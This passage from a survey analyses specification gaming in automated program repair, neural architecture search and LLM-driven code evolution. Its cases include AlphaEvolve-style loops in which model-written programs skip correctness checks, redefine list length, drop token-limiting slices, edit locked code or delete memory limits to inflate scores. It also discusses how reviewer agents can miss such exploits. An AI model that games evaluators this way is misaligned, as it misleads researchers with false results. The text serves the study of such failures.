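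The reruns alone can't show whether the search space lacked correct patches or the search failed to find them. Results from SPR, a later system by Fan Long and Martin Rinard that can make more kinds of edits, suggest that the patches were missing. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) suggests that the older systems could never have repaired the remaining bugs correctly. Prophet, a related system, learned from past human patches which kinds of edits tend to be right and tried those first. It produced correct patches for 14 bugs. In the formula, SPR and Prophet both raise *c* relative to *w* without changing the tests.

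Language models can write code that appears nowhere in the program, so GenProg's limit on *c* doesn't apply to them. But as long as *a* is above zero, some passing patches can still be wrong.

### The deleted answer files

In the best-known GenProg story, from Lehman and colleagues' collection, the fitness function compared each program's output with target output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing.

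In terms of the Price equation, this exploit differs from the ones that take over a population. Once the files are gone, every candidate gets the same score, so the covariance between the score and any trait is zero. Neither the program that deleted the files nor a program that works has an advantage. Selection has stopped, even though the mean score is as high as it can be. A designer could prevent this by keeping the answers where candidates can't write to them and treating a missing file as an error.

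Both the deletion of the files and the flaw in the php tests arose because candidates could affect the evaluator while it was testing them. Better isolation would not have caught the ordinary deletions, which passed only because no test used the feature they removed.

### Held-out tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues used small programs in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* because large ones rarely come with a second, independent test suite. They collected 998 faulty versions of six homework programs from an introductory C course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a model solution. They ran GenProg on the faulty programs with the instructor's tests and held out the generated ones.

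GenProg found a patch for about 60 percent of the programs it tried to repair. By definition, these patches passed all the tests used for selection, but the median patch passed only 75 percent of the held-out tests, and the mean was 69 percent. Many of the programs were already nearly correct, and for these, repair was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's version failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. This time GenProg used the generated tests. One of its patches removed part of a condition and added a rule that often returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six generated tests had a second number smaller than the first, and its input was 2, 0, 1, where the third number is the median. For the instructor's input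 6, 2, 8, the student's version correctly returned 6, but the patched program returned 8.

Smith and colleagues also tried to reduce this overfitting. Removing unnecessary edits from the patches made no measurable difference. Generating several patches for the same bug and choosing the output by vote hardly helped, because the patches were too similar. Averaging repeated tests has the same problem when the error is the same each time.

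The students overfitted too. They could submit their programs as often as they liked and learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. Their final versions failed some held-out tests, and the difference between them and GenProg's patches was not statistically significant. So overfitting doesn't seem to be unique to genetic search, although beginners are a weak comparison.

### The case for imperfect patches

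Smith and colleagues' results partly support the defense that GenProg's test suites were poor. When they gave GenProg only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests, the patches did worse on the held-out tests than with the full set. Qi and colleagues also expect deletion to work less well where tests cover more of the faulty feature. But high coverage doesn't guarantee good patches. The generated tests covered every branch of the model solution, yet patches selected on them did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches selected on the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. And in the reruns on the large programs, GenProg found no correct patches with better tests.

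The other defense is that developers must inspect and validate the patches before installing them, as Le Goues and colleagues wrote in 2012. They said they had not checked every patch themselves. They compared GenProg to companies that pay outsiders for bug fixes. The backup service Tarsnap paid for about 200 such fixes and considered the money well spent, even though some 125 of them only corrected spelling or style. The researchers also cited evidence that even wrong patches can save developers time. Deleting code is also sometimes the right fix. For a Python bug they examined closely, GenProg removed 17 lines of date handling, as the human developers had.

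Qi and colleagues agree that a wrong patch can show where the bug is. Of Kali's 24 plausible but incorrect patches, 13 changed the same line as the developers' fix, and another 5 changed the same function. For that purpose they recommend a tool like Kali, whose patches are simple and easy to recognize as deletions.

It is less certain whether reviewers would notice that a patch is wrong. In an earlier study, developers answered questions about code with GenProg patches as accurately as about code with human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that the study does not show whether any of the developers noticed that the GenProg patches were incorrect. Deleting code makes a program shorter and may well make it easier to understand, so a reviewer who judges a patch by its clarity could favor the same deletions that pass the tests.

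## Neural architecture search with shortened training

GenProg's tests ran quickly but left out much of what the programs had to do. In neural architecture search, where the candidates are designs for neural networks, the main problem is how much computation a good measurement takes. Designers can measure what they want by training each network fully and testing it on new data. But a search compares thousands of designs, too many to train fully, so it scores them after shortened training.

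### What short training rewards

Most of these searches design a *cell*, a small module that the finished network repeats many times. A cell is a graph in which each connection applies an operation, such as a convolution (a learned filter), pooling (which summarizes neighboring values), or a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged).

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, scored 20,000 designs per run. They built a small network from each design and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, for 25 epochs (passes through the training data). One run took 450 graphics processors about a week. If they had trained every network for 600 epochs, as they did with the finalists, a run would have taken more than five months.

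Scoring networks after shortened training favors those that learn fast, as in EVOM. Suppose a network's accuracy after *t* epochs is $L - 60e^{-t/\tau}$ percent, where *L* is its final level and τ is larger for slower learners. A fast design with *L* = 94 and τ = 5 reaches 93.6 percent after 25 epochs. A slow one with *L* = 95 and τ = 10 reaches only 90.1 percent by then and doesn't overtake the fast one until about epoch 41. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that even 300 epochs did not recover the final ranking of several text-predicting networks.

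The way a search shortens training can matter more than the number of epochs. Training normally follows a schedule that starts with large adjustments to the weights and ends with very small ones. In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) compared accuracy after shortened training with accuracy after 200 epochs. The correlation was 0.91 when they compressed the whole schedule into 12 epochs, but 0.75 when they stopped the normal schedule after 12 epochs and only 0.79 when they stopped it after 100.

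Testing designs in smaller networks also saves time but can change the designs' ranking. Yang et al. (2020) found in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* that designs ranked differently in networks of 8 cells than in networks of 20.

### Wide and shallow cells

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) examined the cells from five well-known searches. Evolution produced AmoebaNet, reinforcement learning produced NASNet and ENAS, and gradient-based methods produced DARTS and SNAS. The cells tended to be wide and shallow, meaning that most nodes connected directly to the cell's inputs and the paths to the output were short.

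To find out why, Shu and colleagues rewired the cells at random. The original DARTS cell learned faster and more steadily than its deeper, narrower variants. Changing the operations while keeping the wiring had almost no effect on how fast the cells learned.

They also analyzed a simplified cell without nonlinear operations. In the widest version, node *i* multiplies the input *x* by a single weight matrix, $W_i x$. In the narrowest version, the nodes form a chain, so node *i* computes $W_i W_{i-1}\cdots W_1 x$. The bound on how sharply the gradient can change with $W_i$ is then larger by the factor

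$$\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W_j$. If each eigenvalue is 1.5, the factor for the fourth node is 1.5³, or about 3.4. Sharper changes force training to take smaller steps. The bound on the gradient's noise is larger in the chain too.

But faster learning did not reliably mean better accuracy at the end. For every cell except AmoebaNet, at least one random rewiring had higher accuracy after full training. Shu and colleagues then changed each cell to the widest and shallowest form its search space allowed. The table gives the test error before and after this change, in percent:

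| Cell | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet (evolution) | 2.76 → 2.91 | 17.55 → 17.28 | 32.22 → 33.16 |
| NASNet (reinforcement learning) | 2.65 → 2.80 | 17.06 → 16.86 | 31.88 → 32.05 |
| ENAS (reinforcement learning) | 2.64 → 2.76 | 16.67 → 16.04 | 30.68 → 31.36 |
| DARTS (gradient) | 2.67 → 2.73 | 16.41 → 16.15 | 30.58 → 31.33 |
| SNAS (gradient) | 2.88 → 2.69 | 17.78 → 17.20 | 32.40 → 32.61 |

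The change raised the error for four of the five cells on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered it for all five on CIFAR-100. Many of the differences are small enough that chance in training could explain them. The results show only that the searches favored wide cells more consistently than their final accuracy justified, not that wide cells are bad.

The preference may also have been partly justified. Real and colleagues noticed that their evolved cells had unusually many connections into the output, a trait related to width. When they trained networks that differed in this trait, accuracy rose with the number of connections.

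### The collapse to skip connections

A more extreme failure occurred in DARTS, a non-evolutionary method. DARTS trains one large network in which every connection computes a weighted mixture of all possible operations. Gradient descent adjusts the network's own weights and the mixing weights together. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest mixing weights.

*Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) explains how skip connections can come to dominate the search. Networks with more skip connections converge faster, so the search can reduce its error sooner by raising their mixing weights. At each connection, the weights of all the operations add up to 1, so the other operations lose weight, much as other types lose their share of a population when one type spreads.

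Dong and Yang measured the damage in a search space small enough to train every design. Each cell had six connections and five possible operations for each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. They searched on CIFAR-10 and tested the chosen designs on three sets of images. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Source of the score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
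| DARTS (gradient) | Shared weights | 54.30 | 15.61 | 16.32 |
| GDAS (gradient) | Shared weights | 93.61 | 70.70 | 41.71 |
| ENAS (reinforcement learning) | Shared weights | 53.89 | 13.96 | 14.84 |
| Random search | Shared weights | 84.07 | 52.31 | 26.28 |
| Random search | 12 epochs | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| REINFORCE (reinforcement learning) | 12 epochs | 93.85 | 71.71 | 45.24 |
| Ageing evolution | 12 epochs | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
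| Best design in the space | – | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

DARTS ended with a cell made up entirely of skip connections. The network could still classify some images because the fixed layers around the cells could learn. Ageing evolution, which removes the oldest candidates, and ordinary random search trained each candidate separately. They probably avoided this collapse because a cell with only skip connections scores badly on its own, even though a skip connection can be useful beside convolutions, as in the DARTS mixture.

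GDAS shows that gradient-based search doesn't have to collapse. Dong and Yang caution that they ran DARTS with settings its developers had chosen for a different search space.

Researchers have tried to remedy this by limiting skip connections. According to *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), P-DARTS randomly blocks them early in the search, and DARTS+ can stop the search when a cell contains two or more. Dong and Yang object to using such limits on their benchmark because anyone who already knows the best designs can choose a limit that fits those designs.

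*DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) changed the search objective instead and reached 92.66 percent on CIFAR-10 in the same space. The new version did poorly in a space with no skip connections to choose, because it picked cells that were too deep.

### Ranking with shared weights

With shared weights, each candidate uses the relevant parts of one large set of weights instead of training its own from scratch. Training updates this set for many designs at once. ENAS introduced this method and reduced the computation for a search from thousands of processor-days to about one. But the best weights for one design may not suit another.

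*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared how architectures rank when they share weights with how they rank when trained separately. It measured agreement using Kendall's τ, the fraction of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ near 0.

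For 32 small recurrent networks that predict text, τ averaged −0.004, so ranking them with shared weights ordered pairs no better than chance. For image classifiers, τ fell from 0.441 in the smallest search space to 0.195 in the largest, where about 60 percent of pairs were in the right order.

Yu and colleagues compared random choice with three non-evolutionary search methods: ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which learns to predict a design's performance. In a standard search space for CIFAR-10, random designs averaged 96.48 percent accuracy after full training, and the three searches averaged between 96.62 and 96.86. The difference was small partly because experts had already restricted the space to designs that work well.

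The researchers ran each search ten times on a larger set of 423,624 image classifiers with known accuracies. The best design that NAO found ranked 19,552nd, in the top 4.6 percent. The probability that ten random designs would all rank below it is 0.954¹⁰, or 62 percent. For the best design that ENAS found, the probability was only 7 percent. When the researchers replaced the shared-weight scores with accuracies from separate training, the probabilities rose to 92 percent for NAO and 90 percent for ENAS. The search methods could find good designs when the scores were accurate, but the shared weights had produced poor scores.

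### Ageing evolution

Real and colleagues dealt with a different weakness of short training, which is that a single result can be lucky. Their population contained 100 trained networks. In each cycle, the algorithm drew 25 at random, mutated a copy of the most accurate one's design, trained the new network from scratch and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest network, regardless of its score. The usual version of tournament evolution would have removed the worst of the 25 instead.

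Suppose one network has the highest recorded accuracy by luck. A draw of 25 has a $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22 percent, chance of including it. If no other network beats it, it becomes a parent about 22 times during the 100 cycles before the algorithm removes it. Under the usual rule, it could stay for the whole search and become a parent more than 4,000 times.

With ageing, a design can last only through descendants that also train well. The algorithm left 5 percent of copies unchanged, but it trained and scored those again too. Retraining protects against lucky scores but not against the bias toward fast learning, because a design that learns fast will usually do so again when its descendants train for 25 epochs.

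Ageing gave significantly better final accuracy in four of five small-scale comparisons, all except a set of very short runs on ImageNet. In an artificial problem with noisy scores and no neural networks, ageing also helped more as the problem became harder. Real and colleagues still present the explanation about luck as a conjecture.

They also ran ageing evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each on the same space. Evolution reached half of the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took. After 20,000 networks the two had similar accuracy, and both beat random search. On CIFAR-10 in Dong and Yang's small benchmark, however, evolution beat random search by only 0.22 percentage points.

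The evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning, although the score didn't reward this. Real and colleagues suggest that selection favored speed indirectly. Their machines worked independently, so a network that trained quickly could enter the population and reproduce sooner.

"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" enlarged the best 20 designs from each search and retrained them for 600 epochs. The best one, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41 percent for a NASNet model of similar size. Retraining gives a fair comparison among the finalists, but it can't recover a design that learns slowly if the search has already discarded it.

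### Searches driven by language models

Gradient-based search is still in use. *DASH* (2026) uses it to choose the type of attention in each part of a language model, since some types need less computation than others on long texts. Other recent searches have a language model write new designs as code, so these searches are not limited to a fixed list of operations.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called ASI-Arch. It searched for better forms of linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. It started from DeltaNet, a human design. In each round, the language model received a parent design from the ten best so far, four other good designs, and notes from research papers, and wrote a new design.

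The score was the average of three parts: the improvement in training loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and a rating by another language model. The search tested designs in stages:

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 experiments, of which 1,350 passed |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150, of which 105 counted as state of the art |
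| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

The winners were retrained at a larger scale, though still far below the scale of leading language models. The first check used a network 17 times as large but no more text, which left only about three tokens per parameter, compared with 50 in the search. It may therefore have again favored candidates that learn quickly.

ASI-Arch also guarded against a specific exploit, in which a faulty design can let a language model see the next token it is supposed to predict. The system stopped runs with suspiciously low loss. At the first check, it also changed later tokens and verified that the network's internal values for earlier tokens stayed the same.

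The final check included six benchmarks that the search had not used. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (human design) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |
| Best finalist | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

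The best finalist beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, but its lead was 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. For the five finalists together, the lead shrank from 0.77 to 0.29. Xu and colleagues take the remaining lead as confirmation that the designs had not merely overfitted the search benchmarks. That seems right, but the drop could also reflect some overfitting.

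Mamba2 also beat DeltaNet on the old benchmarks but not on the new ones, although the search had not selected it. The finalists led Mamba2 by 0.06 points on the old benchmarks and 0.42 on the new ones. Some of the shrinkage in their lead over DeltaNet may therefore come from DeltaNet's particular strengths and weaknesses. Because the gains are so small, repeated training runs of the finalists and the human designs would help show how much is luck.

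The language model's rating makes the score harder to interpret. It covers qualities such as novelty and elegance, and its influence on the score grew during the search because the formula flattens large improvements in loss and benchmark results. The ratings kept rising, as expected under selection for them, but this alone doesn't show that the designs improved.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general system that also searches for learning algorithms and ways to select training data. Its architecture results match those of ASI-Arch, with 1,773 rounds, 105 successful designs and a best gain of 0.97 points, so they appear to come from the same search and not from an independent replication.

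## Programs written by language models that exploit the evaluator

ASI-Arch belongs to a family of searches in which a language model writes each new candidate as code. The best known are FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. FunSearch evolves a single function, while AlphaEvolve can change a whole codebase. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch found larger cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve improved algorithms for matrix multiplication and a lower bound for a kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping.

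### How the loop works

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify, as Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* divides the loop that follows into five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from a database of programs, favoring high scores.
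2. It writes a prompt with the parent's code, the problem description and instructions. OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, adds the three highest-scoring programs and two others for variety.
3. The language model replies with an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program and its score in the database.

A run repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times. To keep one successful early program from taking over, AlphaEvolve divides the database into *islands*, populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. It also uses MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by traits such as length. A new program competes only with the one already in its cell.

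Evaluation often runs in stages to save computing time. In the cache search by Poudel and colleagues, each program first ran on 2 percent of the benchmark and needed a score of 45 to go on to a larger sample. In their longest run, about 12 percent of the programs passed.

### A mutation operator that can read the task

GenProg chose its edits largely at random, so it mostly found exploits that a random edit could produce, such as deletions. A language model receives a description of the task and often of the scoring rule. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend putting the evaluation criteria in the prompt, and in their experience clear prompts reduce both invalid programs and exploits. But the model can also use these criteria to write code that fits the test instead of the task. Some newer systems replace the model's single reply with a coding agent, which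 can read the files, run the evaluator and revise its program several times before submitting it.

A language model can write exploits that need several matching changes. One AlphaEvolve user told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." An evaluator that measures the length of such a list gets a false value, even though the evaluator's own code is unchanged. Random edits would almost never produce this exploit, because the new type, its false length and the code that returns the list must all match.

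An exploit doesn't require the model to have intended to cheat. An ordinary programming slip that raises the score spreads just as well.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the low-level programs that run operations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

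Users on X soon tested the published kernels and found that some did not work. One kernel listed as 150 times faster than the original was about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels skip the correctness check. The company said it would strengthen the evaluation and revise its paper.

A speed score depends heavily on the correctness check, because the fastest program is one that skips the work. If the check has a gap, programs that exploit it can easily outscore all those that do the work.

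### Cache policies that discarded nothing

The cache programs that returned every token had the same advantage. Poudel and colleagues found them in two of four 500-iteration runs. They tested the best program from each of those two runs on the full benchmark, RULER, at a setting that required it to discard 88 percent of the cache. Both scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 that the language model scored with its whole cache. The researchers found this suspicious, inspected the tokens, and saw that neither program had discarded any.

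In both programs, the language model had deleted the slice `[-k:]`, which keeps only the *k* top-ranked tokens, and the evaluator did not yet check the length of the list.

After adding the length check, the researchers restored the slice in both programs and ran the full benchmark again:

| Method | RULER score with 88% of the cache discarded |
|---|---|
| Whole cache, nothing discarded | 95.7 |
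| FRC, the policy from the project's main search | 84.6 |
| AdaSnapKV, the best existing method tested | 70.6 |
| First repaired program | 68.2 |
| Second repaired program | 27.0 |

The first repaired program was about as good as the existing methods, while the second was far worse than all of them. Without the slice, every ranking returned the same full set of tokens, so a program's ranking formula had no effect on its score. Selection therefore stopped favoring good formulas, which may be why the two repaired programs performed so differently.

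The length check removed this exploit, but other gaps between score and goal remained. On RULER, which mostly rewards finding particular facts in a long text, FRC did best among the compared methods whenever they had to discard at least 75 percent of the cache. On LongBench-v2, which tests comprehension of long documents, FRC answered 18.7 percent of the questions correctly with 83 percent of the cache discarded, while an existing method answered 26.4 percent correctly. Poudel and colleagues report this as a limitation and recommend a new search for each kind of task.

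### How a false score takes over

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* presents a system called Vesper. Its task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.6340. When the stronger of two models wrote the programs and nothing screened them for exploits, Vesper recorded scores above 10 billion.

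Such a score is plainly impossible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most

$$\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88.$$

The researchers excluded all scores above 3 before reporting the best result, but only after the runs, when the false scores had already influenced the choice of parents.

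An exploiter could take over quickly under Vesper's settings. Vesper had five islands with at most five programs each. It drew the parent from the top fifth by score with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise from the rest. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program, so an exploiter with the top score becomes the parent 70 percent of the time, whether that score is 3 or 10 billion.

Suppose every child of an exploiter inherits the exploit and the island drops its lowest-scoring program to make room. With two exploiters on the island, the chance that the next parent is one of them is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/4, or 77.5 percent. With three it is 85 percent, and with four 92.5 percent. The expected number of new programs on that island until all five are exploiters is

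$$\frac{1}{0.7}+\frac{1}{0.775}+\frac{1}{0.85}+\frac{1}{0.925} \approx 5.$$

After every 50 new programs, each island copies its best programs to its neighbors. If at least one program moves each time, the exploit reaches all five islands within two exchanges when programs are copied in both directions around the ring, or within four when they are copied in only one. Those exchanges take 100 to 200 new programs, and the runs produced several hundred.

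The results don't show how much damage this did. Even without screening, the stronger model's best valid score was 2.63599, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.6358. But that score came from the better of two runs, so the exploit may have appeared late or in only one of them. The calculation also doesn't include the possibility that a coding agent can remove an exploit from its parent's code.

A limit on scores would have stopped the absurd values, but not small errors. If the evaluator let a program overstate each radius by 0.00001, the sum would rise by 0.00026, which is more than Vesper's lead over AlphaEvolve. Scores with a natural maximum have the same problem, since the false 95.6 in the cache search was suspicious but still within the possible range.

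### Locked code and the size of edits

Designers can also try to keep the model from editing the vulnerable code. In OpenEvolve, markers in the source file enclose the part that the model may change. Poudel and colleagues placed the function that selects the tokens outside these markers in an older run, which took about three weeks for 1,500 iterations.

At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 with 83 percent of the cache discarded, close to FRC's 91.2. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. In this program, the language model had rewritten the locked function and dropped the slice there too.

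The lock was only a comment in the file. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the code that applied edits did not reject changes outside them. Another edit in the same run had already cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5.

The researchers report the program from iteration 1,073 as the run's real result, but the search did not keep it. They attribute the loss to a mutation outside the permitted region, not to selection against the program's formula. They are right that selection did not work against the formula, but the mutation would have done little harm if the evaluator had not given it a higher score.

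They propose a short patch that rejects edits outside the markers, a sentence in the prompt about the markers, and a check for programs that return their whole input. They also suggest using a model with stronger reasoning, which they expect to follow an unenforced rule more often than the model used in the long run, which had its reasoning mode switched off.

Cheng and colleagues studied edit size more broadly, in ten problems from computer systems research, and found that exploits became more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite the whole file instead of making small edits. One task was to assign AI models to graphics processors at low cost. With full rewrites, the language model deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In a task about copying data between clouds, the language model was supposed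 to improve only the function that finds routes. A full rewrite left some of the data uncopied and cut the cost by 90 percent.

Small edits make changes to locked code less likely, but only a check on where each edit falls can rule them out. Cheng and colleagues argue that small edits would have protected the memory limit, because the limit could be placed outside the markers. However, they ran that task on OpenEvolve, where the cache run used small edits and still changed locked code.

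Restricting a language model to small edits doesn't prevent exploits within the region it is allowed to change. In one task, programs had to spread the parts of a language model, called experts, across several processors. One program balanced the load by giving 97 percent of the experts no weight. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

Restricting edits can make the search miss good designs that need changes in many places at once. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety, after removing from the file any code that does not have to evolve.

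They also recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of discarding them, because some contain good ideas. In one run, a program that exceeded its limit of 600 seconds became the best program after a repair, with a running time of 2.6 seconds. The cache search has a stricter rule, under which a program that returns the wrong number of tokens gets no score at all. Unlike timing out, returning every token can earn a program a false high score, so giving it a low score is safe only if that completely replaces the false one.

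### Screening before parenthood

Vesper can screen each program after the evaluator has scored it. A second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. If the agent flags a program, Vesper bars it from becoming a parent.

The researchers tested this with two models, gpt-5.2-codex and the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and gave every run the same budget of 40 million tokens. In half of the conditions, the agents could also search the records of earlier attempts. Each condition had two runs:

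| Model | Access to records | Programs per run, screened / unscreened | Flagged | Best valid score, screened / unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 / 742 | 16.6% | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 338 / 452 | 7.8% | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 / 90 | 0% | 2.61232 / 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 / 110 | 0% | 2.62721 / 2.63586 |

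The paper says that screening improved the stronger model's results, but the best scores in its table are equal or lower with screening. With only two runs per condition, these small differences may be due to chance. Screened runs of the stronger model also produced about a quarter fewer programs. The benefit of screening is that every program in the database has passed a review, so nobody has to sort out the impossible scores afterwards.

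The difference between the models seems better supported. If the cheaper model had written exploits at a rate of 7.8 percent, about eight of the 101 programs would have been exploits, but the reviewer flagged none. In the unscreened runs, the cheaper model's programs also never received an impossible score. The researchers conclude that more capable models write more exploits and need more screening. This conflicts with Poudel and colleagues' hope that a stronger model would be safer, but one comparison on one task can't settle the question. A stronger model could also be better at both finding loopholes and following explicit rules.

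The flagged shares are the reviewer's unconfirmed judgments. The cheaper model did all the reviewing, so it may have missed exploits that the stronger model wrote, or flagged programs that contained none.

An exploit is more likely to persist across generations if the reviewer consistently misses its kind than if the reviewer misses exploits at random. Suppose a reviewer catches nine exploits out of ten. If its misses are random, only one in a thousand lineages that keep an exploit will get past it three generations in a row. If it always misses the same kind, that kind passes every time, and the reviewer removes the other exploits that would have competed with it. In this way, Ofria's test in Avida came to favor organisms that replicated fast only when the test was not running.

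### AlphaEvolve's users and the critique agent

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and they ran more than 2,300 experiments. Before a run started, a critique agent in the interface read the setup and looked for weaknesses that AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen programs exploit. Users could also test the setup themselves before starting a long run.

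The mathematicians found the critique agent useful, but exploits remained common. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The critique agent works from a list of known patterns and sees the evaluator before any program has run, so it can easily miss a new exploit. Bäuerle and colleagues describe several of their tools, including those for framing problems, as simple first versions with limited evidence that they work.

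The mathematicians relied mainly on short trial runs. They watched how the score changed, looked at pictures of the constructions, stopped runs that used a loophole, and restarted them with a corrected evaluator. One of them began a problem with several brief runs and ended with runs of several days. This supervision took up the mathematicians' time. They did not have to pay for the computing, but most users would.

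Changing a score to give the search more guidance can also create a loophole. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance, so the participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed partial credit for cutting most of the edges. The participant objected that cutting 99 percent of the edges is a very different problem from cutting them all. The team's answer was to set a high penalty for missed edges.

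The penalty for an uncut edge must be larger than the penalty for an extra hyperplane. Suppose each hyperplane adds 1 point to the score, each uncut edge adds *p* points, and lower scores are better. If *p* is below 1, dropping a hyperplane that is needed for only one edge improves the score, so the search drifts toward incomplete solutions. If *p* is above 1, adding one hyperplane for each uncut edge improves the score of any incomplete solution, so the best possible score belongs to a complete one, though the search can still pass through incomplete solutions.

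Bérczi, one of the participants who published results, reports his in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026). He writes that the mathematician's tasks include designing evaluators "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", turning a pattern found on a finite set of tests into a general statement, and proving that statement.

A proof is a stronger check than any finite set of tests, because a program that works only on the tested cases cannot be proved correct for all cases. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. For some of these, it turned results for a limited number of inputs into a formula for every input. They also combined it with two other AI systems, Deep Think and AlphaProof, to generate proofs. Someone must still check that the proven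 statement is the one the mathematicians intended.

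## Which changes survive in evolved programs

An evolved program that does its task without exploiting flaws in the fitness function may score well because it contains a new algorithm, because it has better constants, or because it came out ahead of hundreds of other candidates by chance. The final score doesn't show which. In 2026, several groups tried to find out by tracing the edits behind the best programs and by comparing evolutionary search with language models that write every program from scratch.

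### Common edits and helpful edits

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* analyzes the records of 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs cover four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five language models and 16 tasks, of which six were mathematical problems in Python and ten were programming-contest problems in C++. A language model labeled about 10,500 edits with one or more of nine types. Its labels exactly matched a researcher's for 74.5 percent of a sample of 200 edits.

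The most common type was tuning, which changes numbers such as step sizes and leaves the algorithm alone. The types most likely to raise the score were different:

| Type of edit | Number of edits | Odds ratio for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an external library | 104 | 3.58 |
| Doing the same computation more efficiently | 464 | 1.61 |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 |

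If other edits raise the score 20 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.55 means edits of this type do so 28 percent of the time. The 3.58 for library changes is the least reliable figure, because only for that type did the model's labels fail the check against the researcher's.

About two thirds of the edits had more than one label, so a type of edit can look helpful only because it often occurs with a helpful one, as hitchhiking traits do. For example, one edit with a large gain both imported two optimization libraries and replaced the algorithm.

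Selection favored tuning somewhat. Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new record for their run as among all edits, and 1.27 times as common in the ancestry of the final best programs. On the mathematical tasks, the best programs were typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program, with 1.70 times as many numeric constants.

### Deleted code that comes back

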